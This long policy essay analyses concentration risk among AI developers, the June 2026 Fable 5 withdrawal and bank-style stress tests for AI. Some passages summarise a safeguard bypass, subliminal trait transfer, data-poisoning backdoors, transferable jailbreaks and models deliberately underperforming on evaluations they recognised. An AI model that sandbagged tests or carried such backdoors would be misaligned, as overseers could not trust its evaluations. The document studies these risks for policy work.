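On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

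The order arrived at 5:21pm in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Two websites that track outages, in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) and Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), give the times of the public notices that followed:

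| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the order |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic posts a notice of the suspension |
| 13 June, 01:26 | Amazon's cloud, AWS, says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 13 June, 08:25 | Netlify, a web hosting company, reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing |

Customers who bought Fable 5 through a cloud company therefore lost it at about the same time as Anthropic's direct customers. GitHub also removed it from Copilot, its programming assistant, that day (GitHub, 2026). Spreading work across AWS regions, a standard precaution against outages, did not help because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. Anthropic restored direct access on 1 July and promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform as quickly as possible.

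The US order made no exception for allies such as Britain, France, Japan and Canada, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that foreign businesses and governments had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two early testers, the security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to an older preview of Mythos, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

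The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took concerns about the model to the administration (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon was also Anthropic's landlord, shareholder, lender and reseller, but a map of their contracts would not have shown that it might report concerns about Anthropic's model to the government.

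The damage seems to have been small. Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that most companies had not yet built anything important on models that were three days old. Anthropic's other models kept working, and many Fable users could switch to Opus 4.8. Withdrawing a model after a year of use could have caused far more trouble.

It is harder to say whether the fallback coped with the extra demand. IsDown lists errors on Opus 4.8 from 02:03 UTC on 13 June, 73 minutes after the suspension notice. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports another 42 minutes of errors on 17 June, and The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) describes errors across several Claude models on 23 June. None of these sources attributes the errors to displaced Fable users. Opus 4.8 also had errors on 8 June, before Fable 5 launched, so the later ones may have been ordinary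 faults.

### Where the users went

The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, found that Anthropic's share of the text sent through OpenRouter fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% two weeks later. The share of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose to 6.7%. The post lists GLM's earlier share as zero, but its daily figures imply 1–2%.

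The post's daily figures cast doubt on its conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's customers. In the three days after the withdrawal, GLM's traffic was below its usual 63 billion tokens (pieces of words) a day. It jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a strong new model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. Many of the users behind that jump might have tried GLM-5.2 even without the withdrawal.

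Anthropic's traffic also fell much less than its share, from 5.95 trillion tokens a week to 5.63 trillion. Its traffic had been about 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5's release. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who buy directly from Anthropic or a large cloud company, and its users are probably quicker than most to switch, since they don't need to open a new account. The withdrawal may have sent some people to competitors, but there was nothing like the run on Aave.

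### An outage that hit competing services

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Cloudflare carries traffic for roughly a fifth of websites and filters out attacks. It published a detailed account of the fault the same day.

An engineer had changed the permissions on a database. As a result, a query that should have returned one copy of a list returned duplicates as well. Cloudflare's software used this list to tell human visitors from bots and had room for 200 entries, more than three times the usual number. The duplicates pushed the list over that limit, and the software crashed on machines around the world.

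Errors began at about 11:20 UTC. The database produced a new list every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so sites kept recovering and failing again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack at first. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and everything worked again at 17:06.

Someone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both that day, even though OpenAI and Anthropic train different models and have different main clouds. Gemini, which runs on Google's own network, would have been a better backup. Cloudflare does not appear in the table of clouds and chips, and a stress test based on the largest contracts would probably leave it out, because developers pay Cloudflare far less than they pay for computing.

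Failures at suppliers of ordinary office software can also disrupt AI developers' products. When Microsoft 365 failed in November 2026, most requests through Claude's tools for reading Microsoft email and calendars also failed, according to notices from Anthropic, but Claude itself kept working.

### Several clouds and backup models

Developers can reply that they already spread their work over several clouds, and their customers can keep a second model ready. These measures help a lot against ordinary faults. Copilot lost reliable access to Fable 5 on 30 July and again on 1 August because of problems at the model's supplier, as GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) and *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) record. Copilot offers models from several developers, so its users could switch to another.

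A backup helps less if it fails for the same reasons as the service it replaces. Suppose two services are each down 1% of the time. If their faults are unrelated, both will be down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each one's downtime comes from a shared supplier, both will be down at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. Adding a third service with the same supplier would not reduce the 44 hours.

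Backups also need spare capacity. Suppose three developers of equal size each use 80% of their computing capacity, and one fails. The other two have room for only half of its work. Each customer's plan to switch might be sensible on its own, but the plans cannot all succeed. The European insurers had a similar problem, since each planned to sell assets without knowing what the others would sell.

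A second American model would have been a good backup in June, but the same government has power over all American developers. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic argued that the reason given for withdrawing Fable 5 would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied it to every developer.

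An open-weight model is a stronger hedge against losing access, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a company runs on its own computers. But it may be less capable. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government test from July 2026 that simulated a 32-step break-in to a company network. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The gap may not matter for routine work. Forrester objects that moving to a Chinese or European supplier only replaces dependence on one government with dependence on another. It recommends that companies list every process that depends on a single model and test a replacement before they need it. Testing matters because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

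Insurance may not cover losses from a defect in a shared model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies provide the models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause a large share of an insurer's customers to file claims at once. It advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at model providers. Several contributors work for insurers, so they know the problem well but also have a commercial interest in it.

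Even if the three companies had equal shares of that 80%, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would be at least 2,133, above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The index counts the three models as separate, so it understates the real concentration if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Monoculture

Computer scientists call it a monoculture when many people rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with a field of a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can be harmful even when the algorithm is the most accurate one available. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own less accurate judgement. Each firm may do better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, the people they hire can be worse on average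 than if neither had, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistakes instead of judging independently.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists in the Federal Reserve System, applies a related idea to AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. It shows that if many agents run on one model, a fault in that model keeps the system's risk from falling below a certain level, however many agents there are. Banks normally reduce risk by making many small loans, because borrowers' troubles partly cancel out. Adding agents that run on the same model doesn't reduce the risk from the model's own faults in this way.

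For example, suppose 100 companies use AI models, and each model has a 1% chance per year of a fault that stops all its users. Half the companies could switch to a second model:

| Models in use | Chance that all 100 companies stop | Chance that at least 50 stop |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two, with unrelated faults | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Two, with half of their faults in common | about 0.5% | about 1.5% |

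In every row, an average of one company stops per year. Adding a second model makes a total failure less likely but a partial failure more likely, rather like dividing ten banks into two separate groups. It helps much less when the models share faults. If the second model were less reliable, with a 3% chance of a fault, the average would double to two companies a year, so using different models can do more harm than good.

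Nagaraj and Lee add that a shared model attracts attackers, who can develop one attack and use it against everyone who relies on the model. Each company also has too little reason to spend on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to others. They conclude that only prevention, including limits on how many agents share a model, can remove the floor, and that monitoring cannot. For irreversible harm, this follows largely from an assumption that review cannot stop the harmful action in time. The assumption seems right for a payment that an agent sends in a second, but less so for an action that needs a person's approval. Their numbers are illustrative, so they do not estimate how large the floor is today.

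### How a flaw can pass from one model to another

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from several models failing in the same way, which can happen if developers train them on similar data or design them similarly. Using two models as a precaution would protect a company against the first kind of failure but perhaps not the second.

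In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and on a task of matching CVs to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Errors were more alike among models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also highly correlated among the largest and most accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

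When two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so checking one model's answers against the other's would reveal a disagreement on only 40% of those questions. The 60% figure does not measure how often both models are wrong. It also does not prove that they inherited the error from a common source, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some answer keys contain mistakes as well, and accurate models will then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. The study also covers exam questions and hiring rather than dangerous behaviour.

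A real flaw could spread in at least four ways. The simplest is through open-weight models. If a popular one has a hidden defect, every company that downloads and adapts it may inherit the defect, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which is a cheap way to copy abilities but can copy other traits too. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write thousands of sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

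The researchers repeated the experiment with a model they had made malicious by training it on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary models.

The explanation lies in the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that training changes the teacher's by a small amount Δθ_T. If the student then takes one small training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, its own change, Δθ_S, satisfies:

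Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≥ 0

The dot product of the student's change and the teacher's change is never negative, so the student moves in roughly the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. Because this holds whatever the outputs are about, reading the training data for bad content may not catch the problem.

In the same experiments, such traits mostly failed to pass between models with different starting points, for example from one of OpenAI's models to one of Alibaba's. The danger is therefore greatest within one developer's family of models, or among the many companies that adapt the same open-weight model. These hidden signals are unlikely to pass a trait from Anthropic's models to Google's, although text that openly contains bad advice could.

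Shared training data is a third route. Most developers collect text from the public web, so an attacker who plants documents there could reach several of them at once. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger one was trained on more than 20 times as much text. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and frontier models are much larger, so the study does not show whether the method could cause dangerous behaviour in them.

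AI developers also share common software. Woodward and Rogoyski describe attackers who put malicious code into public software collections. AI agents that use the code can copy it into other programs, and from there it might enter the training data of new models. The effects could take weeks or months to appear.

Attacks on safeguards can also work on several models without any flaw passing between them. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues searched for strings of characters that made small open-weight models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% of the time on Claude 2. The researchers suggested that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable partly because one of the open models, Vicuna, had learned from ChatGPT conversations. All these models are now obsolete, but the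 low figure for Claude 2 shows that even then, a weakness shared by several models did not have to affect all of them.

### Flaws that cause no outage

Cloudflare's customers noticed its failure within minutes, and engineers could tell when they had fixed it. A flaw in a model's behaviour, however, may produce no error messages. If a model gave dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 answers and companies asked it 10 million questions a day, it would give 1,000 dangerous answers a day, while the service would still measure as 100% available. If nobody noticed for three months, the total would reach about 90,000.

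Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2025, though the problem was with quality rather than safety. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for one of its models to servers set up for a different kind of work. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a change at the end of the month raised it to 16% in the worst hour. Two other bugs appeared around the same time, one of which made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users complained, but Anthropic's tests did not clearly show a problem, and it did not correct the routing until 4 September. The bugs affected its three kinds of chips differently, which made them harder to trace. Using several suppliers protects a developer against losing one of them, but it also makes flaws harder to find.

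Switching to a backup ends an outage for the customers who switch, but it can make a shared safety flaw worse. A company that replaces an unsafe model with one that has the same weakness may believe it has solved the problem. The frozen price of rsETH hid Aave's bad debt in a similar way.

The June order may have concerned a weakness of this kind. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified, and that every model it tested could write the same code to exploit one of them. Anthropic cited this to argue that the finding was minor. It had an interest in saying so, though it also reported that government researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the ability was dangerous, withdrawing two models did little good while the others stayed available.

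Developers have no agreed way to judge how serious such a finding is. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests. The filter protects only Fable 5, so any other model with the same weakness would need its own.

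## Which parts of a bank stress test carry over to AI developers

Bank stress tests are mostly about money. An AI developer could also run short of money and miss a payment to a supplier. But it could lose the computers that run its models, or discover that its model has the same dangerous flaw as its competitors' models. These shocks need separate tests because a reserve against one is often useless against another.

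The table shows how well each part of a bank test works for each shock, including the links and reactions that system-wide tests add:

| Part of the test | Missed payment | Lost compute | Shared safety flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Carries over | Carries over, but in hours rather than quarters | Testers have to invent one |
| Links | Carry over if firms disclose their contracts | Carry over | Hard to map, but testers can try one attack on every model |
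| Loss measure | Dollars | Unmet demand for computing | No agreed unit |
| Buffer | Cash and credit | Spare capacity | Filters and fallback models, which may share the flaw |
| Firms' reactions | Carry over | Carry over | Carry over, but firms may not answer honestly |
| Consequence of failing | Missing | Exists for some cloud companies | Ad hoc |

### Scenarios

In a typical bank stress test, the supervisor writes the scenario, the bank provides data, and the supervisor's model calculates the result, according to Judge in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study Microsoft commissioned. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research group at the London School of Economics, recommends three-year scenarios that advance one quarter at a time, partly to match banks' accounts.

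The quarterly timetable of a bank stress test works for modelling a missed payment. Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers run for years, so a tester could assume that its revenue stops growing and look for the quarter in which its cash runs out. But quarters are too long for modelling a loss of compute. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 lasted less than six hours and would not show up in a quarterly model.

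Records of past outages can help testers decide how severe a compute scenario should be, but testers have much less evidence for a safety-flaw scenario. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that people who disagree about the probability of a disaster can still say what they would do if it happened. This is a good reason to run invented scenarios. But while the organisers of the French system-wide test could call their scenario a 1-in-500 event, nobody can estimate the probability of a flaw that affects several models. Whoever writes the scenario could therefore make almost any developer pass or fail.

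Firms also behave differently when they know a test is coming. American banks in the Federal Reserve's early tests tended to cut dividends and share buybacks in the quarter before a test and to pay out more in other quarters. Supervisors respond by changing the scenario each year. AI testers have a further problem because a model, unlike a bank's loans, can react to the test itself. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that some models have deliberately done worse on evaluations they recognised.

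### Links

A test of missed payments requires data on who owes what to whom. Most of this data is private for AI developers, but there isn't much of it. Five developers and a dozen suppliers form at most 60 developer-supplier pairs, while the 90 European banks in Cont and Schaanning's data could have had 8,010 debts to one another. An authority with the power to demand the contracts could probably collect this data within weeks.

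To test how a developer would cope with losing compute, testers would need to know how much capacity each supplier provides and whether the developer's software would run on another supplier's chips. They would also have to trace the full path of a user's request to find cheap but essential suppliers like Cloudflare.

A flaw could spread from one developer to another through shared training data or common software, and Mehta adds that it could also spread through employees who change jobs. It is hard to say how much any of these links matters, since two developers might share half their training data without their models sharing any dangerous behaviour.

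However, a tester who gets around one model's safeguards can try the same method on every other model that day, whereas bank supervisors cannot cause a recession to find out which banks would fail. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in June, when it checked whether competitors' models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Mehta proposes a central coordinator that would look for patterns across developers, such as one type of attack working on models from two or more of them within a reporting period. No single developer would be likely to see such a pattern by itself.

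### Loss measures and buffers

A bank test can subtract losses from capital because both are in dollars. The same subtraction works for a developer's missed payment, with cash and available credit as the buffer. It also works for lost compute if the tester measures lost and spare compute in the same units.

British financial regulators use a measure of disruption that could suit AI services. Under their rules, a financial firm must identify its important services and decide how much disruption to each would be tolerable. It must then show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. Shelby (2026) objects in *The AI Resilience Gap* that such limits usually concern how long a service is down, so they miss flaws that cause no outage.

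Shelby gives the example of a bank whose credit-scoring model gradually becomes less accurate as the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer. Shelby proposes that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they consider it to have failed. This should work for credit, because loan defaults eventually reveal the errors. This limit would be much harder to apply to a model that helped someone break into a computer network, because the developer might never hear about the damage.

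There is also no obvious way to add up such harms. In the Eisenberg–Noe model, one bank's unpaid debt is another bank's loss, and the accounts have to balance. Mehta acknowledges that AI capabilities have no such accounting identity, which makes a developer's claims about them hard to audit.

The closest things an AI developer has to a capital buffer against a shared flaw are an older model without the flaw, a filter that blocks the dangerous requests, and a quick way to cut off users. Capital is more dependable than any of these because doubling it doubles the loss a bank can absorb, while a second filter with the same blind spot as the first adds no protection.

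### Reactions and consequences

Asking firms how they would react may be the easiest part of a bank stress test to copy. The Bank of England did this with more than 50 firms, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A tester could ask each developer which customers it would serve first if it lost a third of its computing capacity, and which supplier it would call for more. If a developer missed a payment, the main question would be whether its suppliers would give it more time or cut it off.

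Developers' answers about a shared flaw are likely to be less reliable. Suppose one developer withdraws a model, and a competitor suspects its own model has the same flaw. The competitor could investigate and perhaps lose sales, or not investigate and gain customers. In a stress test, it would almost certainly promise to investigate, whether or not it actually would.

The consequence of failing a stress test carries over least well. Bank supervisors can make a bank hold more capital, but no supervisor can make an AI developer hold more cash or spare compute. Stopping dividends would also achieve little at a company that puts all its money into growth. Banning the developer from signing new take-or-pay contracts until it had raised more capital would be closer to what banks face.

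The American government showed in June that it could force a developer to withdraw a model over safety flaws. That is a harsher penalty than most banks face, but no published test preceded it, so the developer, Anthropic, had no pass mark to aim for. Investors benefited from seeing each bank's results in 2009, but publishing how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, so testers would have to tell every affected developer first and publish the details only after a fix.

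### A test with three developers

A small invented example shows how such a test could work for lost compute. Developers X, Y and Z each need 100 units of computing, which they buy from suppliers P, Q and R:

| | From P | From Q | From R |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Y | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Spare capacity | 0 | 15 | 10 |

P fails, so X loses 70 units and Y loses 20. Q and R have 25 spare units between them. If X and Y share these in proportion to their losses, X gets 25 × 70 ÷ 90, or 19.4, and Y gets 5.6. X then runs at 49.4 units and Y at 85.6, while Z still has 100. The total shortage is 65 units.

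X can no longer serve 50.6 units of demand. If half of those users move to Y and Z, they bring another 25.3 units of demand to two companies with no spare capacity. Suppose that they divide equally between Y and Z, and that each developer treats old and new users alike. The share of demand that each can serve is:

| | Before P fails | After P fails | After users move |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 49.4% | 66.2% |
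| Y | 100% | 85.6% | 76.0% |
| Z | 100% | 100% | 88.8% |

Z bought nothing from P and would pass any test limited to its own contracts, but about a ninth of the demand on its service now goes unmet. The total shortage is still 65 units, because moving users changes who goes without computing but not how much computing is available. Similarly, in the Eisenberg–Noe model, debts between banks redistribute losses without adding to them when bankruptcy costs nothing. The shortage could grow if worried customers sent each request to several developers at once.

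This result depends on the assumption that all the computing serves users. Developers also use computing to train new models, and training can usually wait. Suppose that 40 of each developer's 100 units go to training. X's users then need 60 units, and X has 49.4, so it is 10.6 short. Y and Z together have 65.6 units more than their own users need, so by slowing their training, they could easily serve everyone who left X. The whole 65-unit shortage would fall on training, and users might barely notice.

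Changing one assumption turns a serious outage into a delay for researchers. A real test would therefore need data on how each developer divides its computing, and an estimate of whether it would delay its next model to serve a competitor's customers. A developer probably would if those customers paid enough, but one in a close race might refuse.

The choice of supplier matters as well. Going back to the original assumption, with all computing used for customers, here are the results if each supplier fails in turn, before any users move:

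| Supplier that fails | Units it sells | X has | Y has | Z has | Total shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 49.4 | 85.6 | 100 | 65 |
| Q | 80 | 73.8 | 56.3 | 100 | 70 |
| R | 130 | 100 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 115 |

Q sells less than P, but its failure causes a larger shortage because most of the spare capacity is lost with it. A supervisor who ranked suppliers by sales would wrongly place P above Q. Z, which looked safest when P failed, nearly stops working when R fails.

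The other two shocks have different effects in the same example. If X misses a payment to P, every computer still works. P might cut X off, but Y and Z could then rent the 70 units X had been using and serve X's users. The loss would fall on P and its lenders, and a test that counted only computing would show no problem.

If X and Y have to withdraw their models because of a shared flaw, 200 units of computing become idle. Z could rent them and serve everybody, provided its software worked on P's and Q's chips. There is now plenty of computing but a shortage of safe models. If Z's model has the same flaw and nobody has checked, three times as many people will soon be using that model.

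### Mehta's buffer metrics

Mehta's proposal for bank-style rules is the most detailed. It covers models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than those on sale and face fewer rules. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous findings to a government clearing house, which would pass them to expert groups with plans ready. The proposal would also score each model in three ways.

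The first score is Effective Compute-at-Risk, a rough measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Mehta works through a hypothetical research assistant with 3 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute, autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15. Multiplying these gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. But the developer has disclosed only some of what the model can do, so the scheme uses the top of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier. Developers therefore have a reason to disclose more, which is one of the best features of the design.

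The second score counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, with less weight for testers who lack independence or access:

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

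The strictest tier requires 1,000. The third score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The research assistant gets 0.62 and needs 0.75, so it loses its permission to write code into the company's production pipeline until an independent audit, and the developer can't give it more users or tools.

These restrictions would limit the damage from a flawed model, so they work somewhat like a buffer. The testing hours do not, because they only make a hidden flaw less likely, whereas a bank's capital absorbs a loss after it happens. These scores also cannot be subtracted from one another, so the thresholds are matters of judgement, as Mehta accepts.

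A developer could also reach the threshold without much outside scrutiny. The research assistant is 412 weighted hours short, which the developer's own team could make up with about 1,370 more hours of work, while an independent institute with full access would need 412. Mehta suggests giving less credit for hours that repeat earlier work, but it is unclear how anyone would identify those hours.

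A more serious problem is that the scheme measures autonomy and reach relative to the rest of the industry. If every developer doubled both, no score would change unless training compute also rose, even though the scheme is meant to detect simultaneous increases across the industry. Mehta's index of industry-wide surges also uses benchmark results and tests for dangerous capabilities, which might reveal an increase that the main score missed.

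Mehta expects developers to game the scores, as banks have done. Banks can use their own models to estimate risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily and determines how much capital they need. The latest international rules require this total to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives $100 billion and a bank's own model gives $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach that would serve the same purpose. But nobody has a record of harm caused by autonomous AI systems comparable to the decades of loan-default data that bank regulators can use to build a formula.

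Mehta also raises the objection that such ratios could give "the appearance of rigour" and false reassurance, and replies that pilot exercises would calibrate the scores before anyone relied on them. Pilots are a reasonable way to start, but a pass would mean little until the scores had been calibrated. Even then, the scheme would not show whether a developer could pay its suppliers or keep running after losing one.

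### Filing plans in advance

Mengesha's proposal is closer to a system-wide stress test. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for each scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then check the plans against each other for gaps and conflicts.

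This would be useful in the three-developer example. X might plan to replace its lost computing with all 25 spare units at Q and R, while Y plans to take 20 of the same units. Together they would need 45 units, 20 more than are available.

Mengesha sees two reasons why developers would not do enough of this voluntarily. Standby capacity is expensive for a firm, and much of the benefit goes to others. Firms also prefer vague plans because a clear commitment limits how they can respond to competitors. Under the proposal, good plans would therefore earn rewards such as access to public computing or government contracts, and firms could forfeit a bond if they did not act when their own trigger was met.

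The bond could backfire, because a firm that would lose money for ignoring its trigger has a reason to choose one that is very unlikely to occur. An independent panel could reject such plans, but it would need to know roughly what a sensible trigger looks like. Most of the filings would also have to stay confidential, because an attacker could use them to find where the industry is weakest.

### Lessons from who ran the bank tests

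Bank stress tests have worked better when the organisers could deal with the weaknesses they found. In 2009, the US Treasury promised to recapitalise weak banks, backed by $700 billion from Congress. Judge considers this backing critical to the test's rigour, because regulators hesitate to expose weaknesses that they cannot contain. An authority testing AI developers might prefer a mild scenario, or keep the results to itself, if it could neither replace lost computing capacity nor repair a flawed model.

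The testers also need to be independent of the companies they test. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they created, and the agencies helped design those securities. As a result, many of the securities were almost certain to get top ratings. AI developers could get equally flattering results if they paid their evaluators and knew the questions in advance.

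Independence from politicians also matters. The Federal Reserve has legal protection from political pressure that most agencies lack. CAISI, the American government's AI evaluation centre, has much less, and in 2025 the administration redirected it towards standards and innovation, as Mehta notes. An agency whose purpose might change after each election would find it difficult to run a credible annual test.

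Many countries introduced bank stress tests without a treaty, even though strict rules might have driven banks elsewhere, which suggests that AI tests could spread in the same way. But other countries were copying an American test that seemed to have helped end a panic, and no AI test has had a success like that.

### What authorities do now

The Federal Reserve has begun preparing AI scenarios, but not to test individual AI developers. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said on 16 November 2026 that staff were using simplified models to produce "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). In the best case he described, AI raises productivity, many people share the gains and employment stays high. He also mentioned widespread job losses and attacks on critical infrastructure.

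Warsh's financial scenario is the most relevant to a stress test. In it, after heavy investment and large gains in share prices, the expected returns from AI fall, share prices drop and unemployment rises (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). A missed-payment test could start from this scenario, but the Fed would still need to add the contracts between developers and suppliers and work out who would fail to pay whom.

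The speech opened a conference of the Fed's task force on productivity and jobs, which studies what AI means for the Fed's goals of high employment and low inflation, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026). All three of its leaders have links to the AI industry. They are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic. They know the subject well, but it would be better if some of the people judging how badly AI could go wrong had no stake in the industry.

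Britain's Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if many financial firms rely on it and its failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England's *Joint foreword* (2024) explains that disruption at one such supplier could spread through the system or cause a loss of confidence. According to Tech Monitor, designated suppliers have to test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents.

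The first four UK designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A committee of MPs had asked in January for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

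The omission may soon matter. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026). Some of these systems presumably use models that run on a designated provider's cloud. Supervising that provider would make an outage less likely, but it would not reveal a flaw in the model.

The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. In November 2025 it designated 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in January British and European regulators agreed to cooperate on oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The EU list still had 19 companies when Britain announced its first four, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties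 to the UK financial system*.

All these programmes protect someone other than the AI developers and most of their users:

| Programme | What it examines | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Fed staff scenarios | How AI could affect the American economy | Workers and consumers, through employment and inflation |
| British critical third parties | Specified services that nine suppliers provide to finance | British financial firms and their customers |
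| EU critical providers | Technology services that 19 suppliers provide to finance | European financial firms and their customers |

If P in the three-developer example were a designated cloud company and lost only half its capacity, it could satisfy financial regulators by keeping the banks' systems running and cutting off X. The banks would be safe unless they also used X's model, and X's other customers would bear more of the shortage. Rules for one industry can therefore move disruption to another, just as a developer's backup plan can take capacity from its competitors.

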